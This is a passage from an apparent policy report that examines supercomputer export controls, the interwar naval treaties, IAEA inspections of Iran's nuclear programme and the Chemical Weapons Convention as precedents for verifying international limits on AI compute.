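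All these sales came to light after delivery, and Milhollin thought nobody would have known about the Silicon Graphics sale if the minister had not boasted. Congress therefore tightened the rules in November 1997. Exporters now had to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and the sale needed a licence if any reviewing agency objected within ten days. After delivery, the Commerce Department had to verify how the buyer was using the machine.

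China allowed no checks until 1998, and a Senate committee's majority reported that no supercomputer sold there had been checked before or after shipment. Beijing then agreed to visits, but American officials conceded that no country would accept them without notice. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue. Many were for computers no longer advanced enough to control, because the law set a fixed speed threshold that ordinary machines soon reached. Meanwhile the Chinese authorities were refusing access to advanced computers with possible military uses. The United States could respond by delaying future licences, but China could buy more and more of what it wanted without one.

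### What the controls achieved

Goodman and colleagues thought the controls had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War, with few known cases in which a hostile state secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. Johnston dates this success to before the mid- to late 1980s. The Soviet Union did lag behind the West. Its most powerful computer in series production, introduced in the mid-1980s, performed 94 million floating-point operations per second, while the original Cray of a decade earlier had a theoretical peak of 160 million.

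That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The Soviet microelectronics industry was poor for many reasons, and a count of known diversions omits undiscovered ones. The absence of machines also does not show which weapons the Soviet Union failed to build because it lacked them. The record does support the conclusion that the controls kept nearly all of the fastest computers out of Soviet hands for about a decade.

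The opposite view, that the controls only reduced American firms' sales, rests largely on the industry's own figures. The Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, estimated that the restrictions still in force after 1993 reduced sales by $640 million and employment by 12,240 jobs. But in 1991 most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan, where the safeguards were light or absent. As late as 2004 China took only 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components. The complaint is much stronger for the 1990s, when the rules covered ordinary workstations and delayed sales of products with short lives. The benefits of the controls were also shrinking by then, so the two views mostly apply to different periods.

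The early success came more from the nature of the product than from the agreement. A supercomputer in 1984 was large, rare and dependent on its maker's engineers, and two governments had authority over every firm that could supply one. Clusters of ordinary computers had none of these properties. AI chips, which the United States has controlled since 2022, again come from a handful of companies, but those companies sell millions of them, and buyers can run them without the maker's staff on site.

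## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The United States and Japan used their supercomputer agreements to restrict other countries, whereas the naval treaties between the world wars restricted the rival powers that signed them. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their battleship fleets at fixed, unequal totals. Battleships were the most expensive weapons of the time. The treaties provided for no inspectors or penalties, yet the caps stayed in force from 1923 until the end of 1936.

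### The Washington terms

After the First World War, the three largest naval powers all had ambitious building plans and strained budgets. Japan's naval spending almost tripled, from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921 (Fanning 1994, *Peace and Disarmament*). The American government invited the other powers to a conference in Washington, where five countries signed a naval treaty in February 1922.

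The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) capped the total tonnage of each party's capital ships and aircraft carriers. It defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns with a calibre of more than 8 inches. In practice, these were battleships and battlecruisers.

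| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship totals were in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, no party could begin building one for ten years from November 1921, a pause known as the building holiday. The parties also had to dispose of their excess ships. The first American list included 28 ships, 13 of them still under construction.

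The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications in many of their Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan). The parties' shipyards could not build warships larger than the treaty allowed for countries outside it, and no party could give or sell its own warships to a foreign navy.

### Why the parties accepted unequal fleets

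Japan wanted to be allowed 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. Naval staff in both countries thought this difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war. The American negotiators knew how far they could push, because a codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley was reading Japanese telegrams, including one that disclosed the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept. The U.S. Army puts the bureau's output at nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. The codebreaking probably mattered less than its fame suggests. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*, the New York Times had guessed Japan's limit, and Britain and the United States were both insisting on the 5:5:3 ratio from strong positions.

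Japan also had good reasons to settle for 60 per cent. The United States could outbuild it, so an unrestrained race would have left Japan further behind. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, valued a treaty that would make the Americans cut a fleet threatening Japan. The ban on new bases also helped Japan, because the American fleet would struggle to fight in the western Pacific without fortified harbours. Most American naval officers opposed the treaty, and their senior advisory board concluded that it left the Philippines open to attack.

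The United States scrapped more ships than any other country, but Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes realised the public would not support the cost of a large fleet. Britain formally conceded equality but kept the stronger navy. France accepted its share grudgingly, declaring at ratification that the ratios did not reflect its maritime interests and could not extend to other types of ship. For the three largest powers, the unequal numbers were part of a fairly balanced bargain, the kind Fearon expected to be easier to enforce.

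### How the rivals watched each other

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of the arms agreements between the wars, found no sign that the negotiators of any naval treaty had considered a control agency. They relied on battleships being very hard to hide. Building one in a shipyard took several years, and the treaty's schedule for replacing old ships allowed three years between laying the keel and completion. A government that learned of an illegal keel would therefore have time to start a ship of its own.

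Each party had to tell the others when it authorised, began and completed a capital ship or carrier, and give the ship's dimensions. The others could compare these notices with reports from their naval attachés, the officers posted to their embassies. The parties spent very little money on this work. Munson, an American naval officer, writes that the US naval intelligence office shrank from more than 300 people in 1918 to 42 in 1920, and that the navy often chose attachés for their private wealth because their pay didn't cover the expenses of diplomatic life abroad. Even so, the 1968 study found that attachés rarely complained that they lacked the information to judge compliance.

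Nobody had the authority to rule on a breach. By custom, a violation by one party released the others from their obligations, so the penalty for cheating was a renewed arms race. The same kind of threat keeps players cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The system worked worst where attachés could not go. Japan governed former German islands in the central Pacific and let no foreign naval observers tour them. American officers had at first scorned inspections, but they came to suspect that Japan was secretly fortifying the islands and wished they could check. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found nothing in Japanese records to support the suspicion, but by then the suspicion had helped convince American officials that Japan was unlikely to honour any treaty.

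The same study compares the naval treaties with the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany under Allied inspection and was violated far more often. It concludes that compliance depended on whether a state had agreed to the terms freely, not on how closely it was supervised. It is plausible that compliance depended on free agreement, but the claim about supervision is weaker, because the Allies sent inspectors where they expected resistance, and inspectors find breaches that would otherwise stay hidden.

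### The race moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty limited warships other than capital ships and carriers to 10,000 tons each and guns of no more than 8 inches, but it did not limit their number. The negotiators left this gap knowingly, because France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines and Britain would not limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need against them.

Cruisers were medium-sized ships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. Before 1922 they normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns. After 1922 the treaty maximum of 10,000 tons became the standard size. Within about two years Japan had begun four cruisers of that size, the British naval staff had recommended 17, and American admirals had asked for 16, of which Congress authorised eight. The treaty was partly responsible, because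 the suspension of battleship building made cruisers more important to every navy, but American officers had wanted ships of this size even before the conference. When the three largest naval powers capped the heavier cruisers in 1930, they allowed themselves a combined 45 ships totalling 435,200 tons, well above Japan's entire allowance of capital ships.

The treaty expressly let each party convert two of the condemned ships into aircraft carriers and counted them against its carrier total. Fanning is therefore too harsh in calling the building holiday a sham because Britain and the United States made such conversions. A fairer description is the quip he repeats from the time, that the race had slowed from "a fast gallop to a slow trot".

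Some navies also understated their ships' weight. The treaty measured ships by standard displacement, their weight with crew, weapons and supplies aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, notes that no ship was ever in that condition. It describes extensive cheating and names Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst case. The 1968 study, however, concluded that the signatories appear to have honoured the naval treaties. That conclusion is more credible for the number of ships, which an attaché could count, than for their weight, which he could not measure from the quayside. A cap on training compute would resemble the limit on weight, because an outside observer could not measure compute directly either.

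### A lobbyist at Geneva

In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva but failed to extend the ratios to cruisers and other smaller ships. Britain wanted a high total to guard its trade routes across the world. The Americans wanted equality with Britain at a level Congress would pay for, and the two also disagreed about how many heavy cruisers each should have. Japan again asked for 70 per cent.

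William B. Shearer, a self-proclaimed naval expert, worked in Geneva to bring about that failure. He had lobbied Congress in 1924 with figures from internal navy records. Time's *Army & Navy* reported that he spent six weeks at the conference spreading statistics meant to keep the British and American positions apart, and took credit when it collapsed. He later gave members of Congress the same material to support a bill for 15 new cruisers.

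The affair became a scandal in 1929, when Shearer sued three American shipbuilding companies for $257,655 in back pay. According to Time's *National Affairs*, he said they had already paid him $25,000. President Herbert Hoover publicly asked the companies for an explanation, and a Senate subcommittee opened hearings. One shipbuilder's president testified that three firms had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all but had not authorised him to enter the cruiser controversy, the Australian Press Association reported. In a letter reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Bethlehem Steel told Hoover that, as far as its leaders could recall, they had not known Shearer existed until December 1927.

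Shearer probably made little difference to the outcome. He was suing for his fee, so he had good reason to exaggerate his influence, and the governments' dispute over cruisers was enough to make the talks fail. The Australian Press Association's *Big Navy Propaganda* reports him testifying that no American delegate had wanted the talks to fail. But he was paid by firms that stood to win contracts if the limits failed. Chip makers and AI developers would have a similar interest in defeating a limit on compute.

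### The London bargain and the escalator clause

The powers tried again in London in 1930. The treaty, which the naval reference site NavWeaps reproduces as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and removed nine more capital ships from service. The United States, Britain and Japan also capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and agreed to report each new ship within a month of starting it and again within a month of finishing it. Japan's total limit for these classes was about 70 per cent of the American one. Its limit for heavy cruisers was only 60 per cent, but the Americans agreed to delay their last three so that Japan would stay above 70 per cent for most of the treaty's term.

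Robert Craigie, Britain's chief negotiator, had suggested that delay. He knew what each side would accept because British codebreakers were reading every delegation's messages, whereas the United States had closed Yardley's bureau a few months earlier. Intercepted telegrams showed that Japanese ministers feared the cost of replacing their old battleships, work they would have to begin if the talks failed. Craigie warned a Japanese diplomat that failure would also lead the Americans to build on a large scale. The Japanese government accepted the compromise over its navy's objections. An assassin later killed Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi because of the compromise, and Fanning says the killing contributed to the fall of Japan's last liberal cabinet before 1945.

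France and Italy stayed out of the new caps, so the other three parties needed protection against what those two might build. Article 21, an escalator clause, let any of the three exceed its caps if it believed that new construction by an outsider threatened its security. That party had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then add a proportionate amount in the same class. This let a party respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty or upsetting the balance among the three. The clause was weak because each party judged its own need, and the others could respond only by building more themselves. It also did not restrain a member that simply wanted a larger share.

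### Japan gives notice

The Washington treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934. The London limits on smaller ships were due to expire on the same day, so the powers met again in 1935 to negotiate a replacement. Japan refused to discuss anything else until Britain and the United States accepted its right to an equal fleet. When they refused, the Japanese delegates walked out.

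Japan had broken no rule by leaving, so better inspections would not have helped, and the treaty set no penalty for withdrawal. The other parties' only protection was two years' notice, plus the three or so years Japan would then need to finish a battleship begun after the limits lapsed. Two years' notice would give much less protection in computing, because training compute has been growing so fast.

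By 1935, the prospect of the United States building more warships, the one remaining deterrent, was no longer effective. The United States had let its fleet fall so far below the permitted level that the real balance was closer to 5:4:3. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study argues that American voters had become so attached to naval cuts that President Franklin Roosevelt's administration could not threaten to resume the naval arms race.

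The last treaty, signed in London in 1936 without Japan, dropped the caps on total tonnage. It limited only the size and guns of individual ships and required the parties to exchange their building plans each year. It also had broader escape clauses. Naval Gazing (2019) notes that a signatory could in theory declare the whole treaty void if it thought its security required doing so.

### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

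Defenders of the treaties say they were never designed to prevent a world war, though critics blame them for failing to do so. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) endorses the historian John Jordan's argument that the Washington treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five parties fairly well. For 14 years the three largest navies started building no battleships except two that the treaty allowed Britain.

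The treaty caps did bind Japan. The 1968 study points out that, given America's reluctance to build, the gap between the two fleets might have grown much wider without them. There is also some support for the sceptical view that the treaties held only while no party wanted more. The study finds that naval limits failed when a signatory put its ambition for empire above its concern for economy, and the United States was hardly restrained by its cap because it did not build up to it.

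The events of 1930 are the best evidence against the sceptics. Japan's navy wanted more ships than the treaty allowed, but its government overruled it because a new arms race looked more expensive than the compromise. Five years later, Japan had leaders who cared less about the expense, and the United States was unwilling to build warships.

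## Nuclear inspections and the Iran agreement

The naval powers had no inspectors and nobody to rule on a breach, whereas nuclear agreements provide for both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its commitments, the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. Iran has been through most of this procedure twice, so its case shows what can happen after inspectors detect a problem.

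### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its parties into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, provided they let the IAEA check that they are not using it to make weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are in danger. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving, and it tested its first bomb in 2006.

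For a state without nuclear weapons, the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. They are meant to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of material in good time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Inspectors have no power to stop a diversion themselves.

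### Counting uranium and plutonium

A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. Operators divide each plant into areas and measure everything that enters or leaves them. At regular intervals they count the stock and work out whether any is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and counts 548 kg at the end has 2 kg unaccounted for. Inspectors check the figures by weighing containers, taking samples and comparing one plant's shipments with another's receipts. A small discrepancy may only be measurement error, but at a large plant that error can be big enough to hide a theft. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, a thief could take 80 kg without the loss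 standing out.

Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it. Because this record is unbroken, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. According to the IAEA (2015), the agency applied more than 23,000 seals and operated more than 2,600 monitoring and measuring systems in 2014, with a regular safeguards budget of €131 million.

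Two numbers determine how intensively the IAEA inspects. The first, a significant quantity, is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The second is the time allowed for detection. As *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains, this should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components, assuming it had already built the workshops and tested the other parts of the weapon. The goal is therefore one month for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for uranium that still needs enriching.

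Counting declared material does not reveal a plant that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they already visited. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a further agreement that each state may choose to accept. It lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice, according to the IAEA, and collect environmental samples elsewhere. Dust from a wall can contain uranium particles years after the equipment has gone. By January 2021 the protocol was in force in 136 states.

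Inspectors could account for AI chips much as they do for uranium, but they could not track training runs this way because training leaves no physical material to measure.

### How much doubt to accept

Inspections never remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they will accept. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks describes each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty that government could tolerate, and neither came from seismologists.

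Suppose instruments recorded 70 tremors a year that might be explosions, inspectors chose among them at random, and a cheater carried out five secret tests. Three inspections a year would have a 20 per cent chance of inspecting the site of at least one test, and seven would have a 42 per cent chance. Scientists can calculate these percentages, but they cannot say whether a 42 per cent risk of exposure would deter a cheater, or whether the better odds justify admitting foreign inspectors, who might also be spies, four more times a year.

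Rivals accepted much closer inspection under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked the trucks leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side's resident inspectors watched the gate of only one factory. The United States later accused Russia of building a missile with a banned range. The treaty provided only for talks about such disputes, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Using a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that two-party agreements nearly always rely on the parties to inspect each other, while agreements among many states use an international body about half the time. They recommend an international body for AI.

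### Iran's hidden plants

Iran's safeguards agreement took effect in 1974. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors then found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for nearly two decades.

The NPT does not forbid enrichment, which makes such cases difficult. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas to separate out the heavier atoms. A plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium has seven atoms of uranium-235. If it loses none of the seven, it must remove about 809 of the other 993 atoms to reach 3.67 per cent, enough for reactor fuel. Only about five of the others remain at 60 per cent, and about one at weapons grade, which is around 90 per cent. A country that makes fuel for power stations has therefore already done most of the enrichment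 work needed to make material for a bomb.

The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 but stopped in February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions when it refused, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). These sanctions, and harsher ones from the United States and the European Union, badly damaged Iran's economy. Yet Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. The sanctions had made the programme expensive without stopping it, but other governments could offer to ease them in return for limits.

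### The limits and snapback of 2015

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the UN Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the EU. Iran would accept limits well beyond what the NPT requires, and the other parties would lift most nuclear-related sanctions. The main limits took effect in January 2016.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent uranium-235 | 15 years |
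| Enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, containing about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest model | 10 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge production | IAEA monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium mines and mills | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the agreement. That would give other governments time to notice a breach and respond. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again, and a dispute over access to a suspect site could last no more than 24 days. The IAEA (2025) puts the cost of the protocol and the other monitoring at €10.4 million a year.

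Negotiators also had to plan for a serious breach. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions, and Russia or China might have protected Iran. The agreement therefore included a clause known as snapback. A party that believed Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments could notify the Council, which then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. If it did not, six earlier resolutions came back into force. Any Western permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions alone by vetoing the resolution to continue relief. The clause was due to expire in October 2025.

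### Withdrawal and breach

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018, objecting that the limits were temporary and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. He also restored American sanctions, which threatened both American and foreign companies that dealt with Iran. European firms left, and Iran lost most of the trade it had been promised.

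Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level, which it called a response to the withdrawal. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. In April it began enriching to 60 per cent. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had given up the right by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany still had the right but held back for years, probably because using it would have ended the talks and endangered the remaining inspections.

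Another dispute concerned uranium traces that the IAEA found at sites Iran had never declared. After an agreement in August 2020, inspectors visited one of two suspect locations and took samples under the Additional Protocol, Crisis Group reported at the time. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that Iran had failed to give technically credible explanations for the traces, according to UN News (2025). On 12 June the board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any. The agency aims to detect missing bomb material within a month, but its board took about six years to reach a judgement on these sites.

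### The strikes and the return of sanctions

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the board's vote, and inspectors were due to visit it the next morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the inspectors never reached the plant. On 22 June 2025 the United States attacked three nuclear facilities, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for their safety.

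The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. They also left the IAEA unable to keep track of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, nearly 50 times the 2015 limit. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, which contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235. If Iran enriched it further, that would be enough for ten bombs, counting one "significant quantity" (25 kg) per bomb. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg before the attacks.

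On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, less than two months before the clause expired. The Council did not vote to continue the sanctions relief, and the old sanctions resolutions returned at the end of September. Russia and China rejected the result. In a Security Council debate transcribed in *Non-proliferation*, China said that the resolution behind the 2015 agreement had expired on 18 October and that the Council had finished with the matter. Snapback had worked as a voting procedure, but it could not make Russia and China, two of Iran's most powerful partners, apply sanctions they considered void.

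Inspections partly recovered for a time. In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for visiting all declared sites, and by November inspectors had been to many of the undamaged ones, according to the IAEA (2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that on 20 November the board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to demand full compliance. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

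### War and what inspectors can see now

In February 2026 the United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, hitting some nuclear sites, and the inspectors stopped work. The American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. According to a text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), the memorandum allowed for Iran's uranium stock to be diluted inside the country under IAEA supervision as part of a final settlement. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and fighting resumed.

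The board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the step as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. The Europeans had already used snapback, the one penalty that a veto could not stop, a year earlier.

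Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. Since the war began in February, IAEA inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and accounts for three of the 22. They depend largely on commercial satellite images to monitor the other sites. Early in 2026, these images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, but inspectors could not tell from them what the vehicles carried. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the 60 per cent material is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency does not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant, how many centrifuges Iran has or whether Iran is enriching at all. By November 2026, it had gone 17 months without checking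 material that it should normally verify every month.

Iran says the attacks have made inspections impossible. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), cited Vienna Convention rules that let a state suspend a treaty duty when events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. Najafi added that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors and had never reported any diversion of material. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) answered for the United States, Britain, France and Germany that no state may suspend safeguards, and that the IAEA saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away from the damaged sites.

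Iran's argument is strongest for bombed buildings during a war and much weaker for undamaged ones such as the Tehran research reactor, which Iran has also kept closed to inspectors while admitting them to Bushehr. Iran's fear of what inspectors might reveal is easier to understand. In November it complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme and insisted on confidentiality, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). This is the conflict Coe and Vaynman described between proving compliance and exposing targets. If inspectors located the surviving uranium, their findings could reassure other governments or help them choose where to bomb. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times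 of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

Iran remains bound by the NPT and its safeguards agreement. Western governments say it is also bound by the restored resolutions, which require it to suspend all enrichment, but Iran, Russia and China do not accept them. Damage to its plants, economic pressure and the danger of further attacks probably restrain Iran more than any of these texts.

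Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded the secret effort that inspectors uncovered a decade later. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had not declared, and no evidence has emerged that Syria built another. The strikes on Iran removed much of its capacity to enrich uranium, but nobody outside the country can measure how long the delay will last. Any government that attacked or sabotaged a rival's AI project would face a similar problem, since it might no longer be able to monitor whatever survived.

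### Why the agreement failed

On one reading, the agreement was working until the United States, its most powerful party, withdrew. The order of events supports this reading, since Iran kept to the limits while it was receiving the benefits and for a year afterwards, and produced all of its 60 per cent uranium after the withdrawal. Its response resembled the grim trigger strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that Iran moved in steps and left room for negotiation.

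The American withdrawal does not account for everything Iran did. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has little civilian use, and no other country without nuclear weapons has accumulated any. Iran's duty to explain the traces at undeclared sites came from its safeguards agreement, which remained in force regardless of the withdrawal.

Critics of the agreement reply that its limits were too weak or too short-lived. The cap on centrifuges was due to end in January 2026, and the limits on enrichment and the stockpile in 2031. Iran could also research faster centrifuges in the meantime, and it would be hard to undo what it learned. Once Iran decided to exceed the limits, it raised its enrichment level from 3.67 to 60 per cent in less than two years. In April 2026 Grossi said that the 2015 terms could not be the basis of a new agreement because Iran's programme had changed too much, according to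 UN News' *2015 nuclear deal ‘no basis’ for any new agreement with Iran* (2026). But most of that change came after the limits had collapsed, so it is poor evidence that they were inadequate in 2015.

The first reading explains the collapse better, because the limits held while both sides complied. The second raises a problem that would have remained even if the United States had stayed in the agreement. The parties would have needed a new agreement before 2031, and Iran's bargaining position would have improved as each cap neared its end. No one can know whether they could have reached one.

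Longer-lasting limits would not have protected the agreement against an American withdrawal. Snapback gave Western governments a quick way to punish Iran, but Iran had no comparable way to punish the United States. The other parties could not replace the trade Iran lost to American sanctions. Iran's main remedy was to stop observing the limits itself, the same remedy the naval powers had relied on.

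## Two treaties that bind private industry, on chemical weapons and ozone

The centrifuges that inspectors counted in Iran belonged to the state. Most chemical plants, like most AI chips, belong to private companies, but two treaties between states regulate those companies too. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all production of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens commercial plants to international inspectors. Both treaties require governments to control their own firms, and the Montreal Protocol also made it expensive for a government not to join.

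### Sorting chemicals by their uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its 193 parties to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone makes or keeps it to harm people. The ban depends on purpose because many poisons have ordinary uses, so a list of banned substances would not have been enough. Water companies, for example, disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

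Inspectors cannot observe a purpose, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, that determine how closely inspectors watch each chemical. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections from The Hague. Its *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons, and its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) sets out the criteria for the schedules.

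| Schedule | Chemicals | Example | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developed as weapons, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned |
| 2 | Usable for weapons, with some legitimate uses and small-scale production | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Banned |
| 3 | Usable for weapons, with large-scale commercial production | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use |

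A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine or protection against attack. The convention also covers some plants that make no scheduled chemicals but could switch to making weapons. A site must declare itself if it makes more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals a year, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. The limit falls to 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. A compute threshold would similarly use the size of an operation as a rough guide to the harm it could do.

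### From treaty to company

Each party must turn the treaty's prohibitions into criminal law. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists the minimum every country needs, including penalties, controls on imports and exports, jurisdiction over crimes its citizens commit abroad, and a national authority. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported passing such laws, and 130 of those had covered every item. The remaining 27 parties had passed no law or had not reported one, and only nine of them answered that year's request for information. Twenty-eight years after the treaty took effect, about a third of the parties still had not reported a complete law. Most of those countries probably have little chemical industry, but if countries were as slow to implement an agreement on computing, a firm could put its data centre in one with weak rules.

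In Britain, companies send their figures to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), which compiles the national declaration for the OPCW and licenses work with the most dangerous chemicals. DESNZ reports to Parliament on this work each year, as in its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The United States passed its own law in 1998. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty on AI, cites that law as a precedent for restricting domestic firms to meet a treaty commitment. The law is also a precedent for a legislature weakening a treaty, because Congress let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

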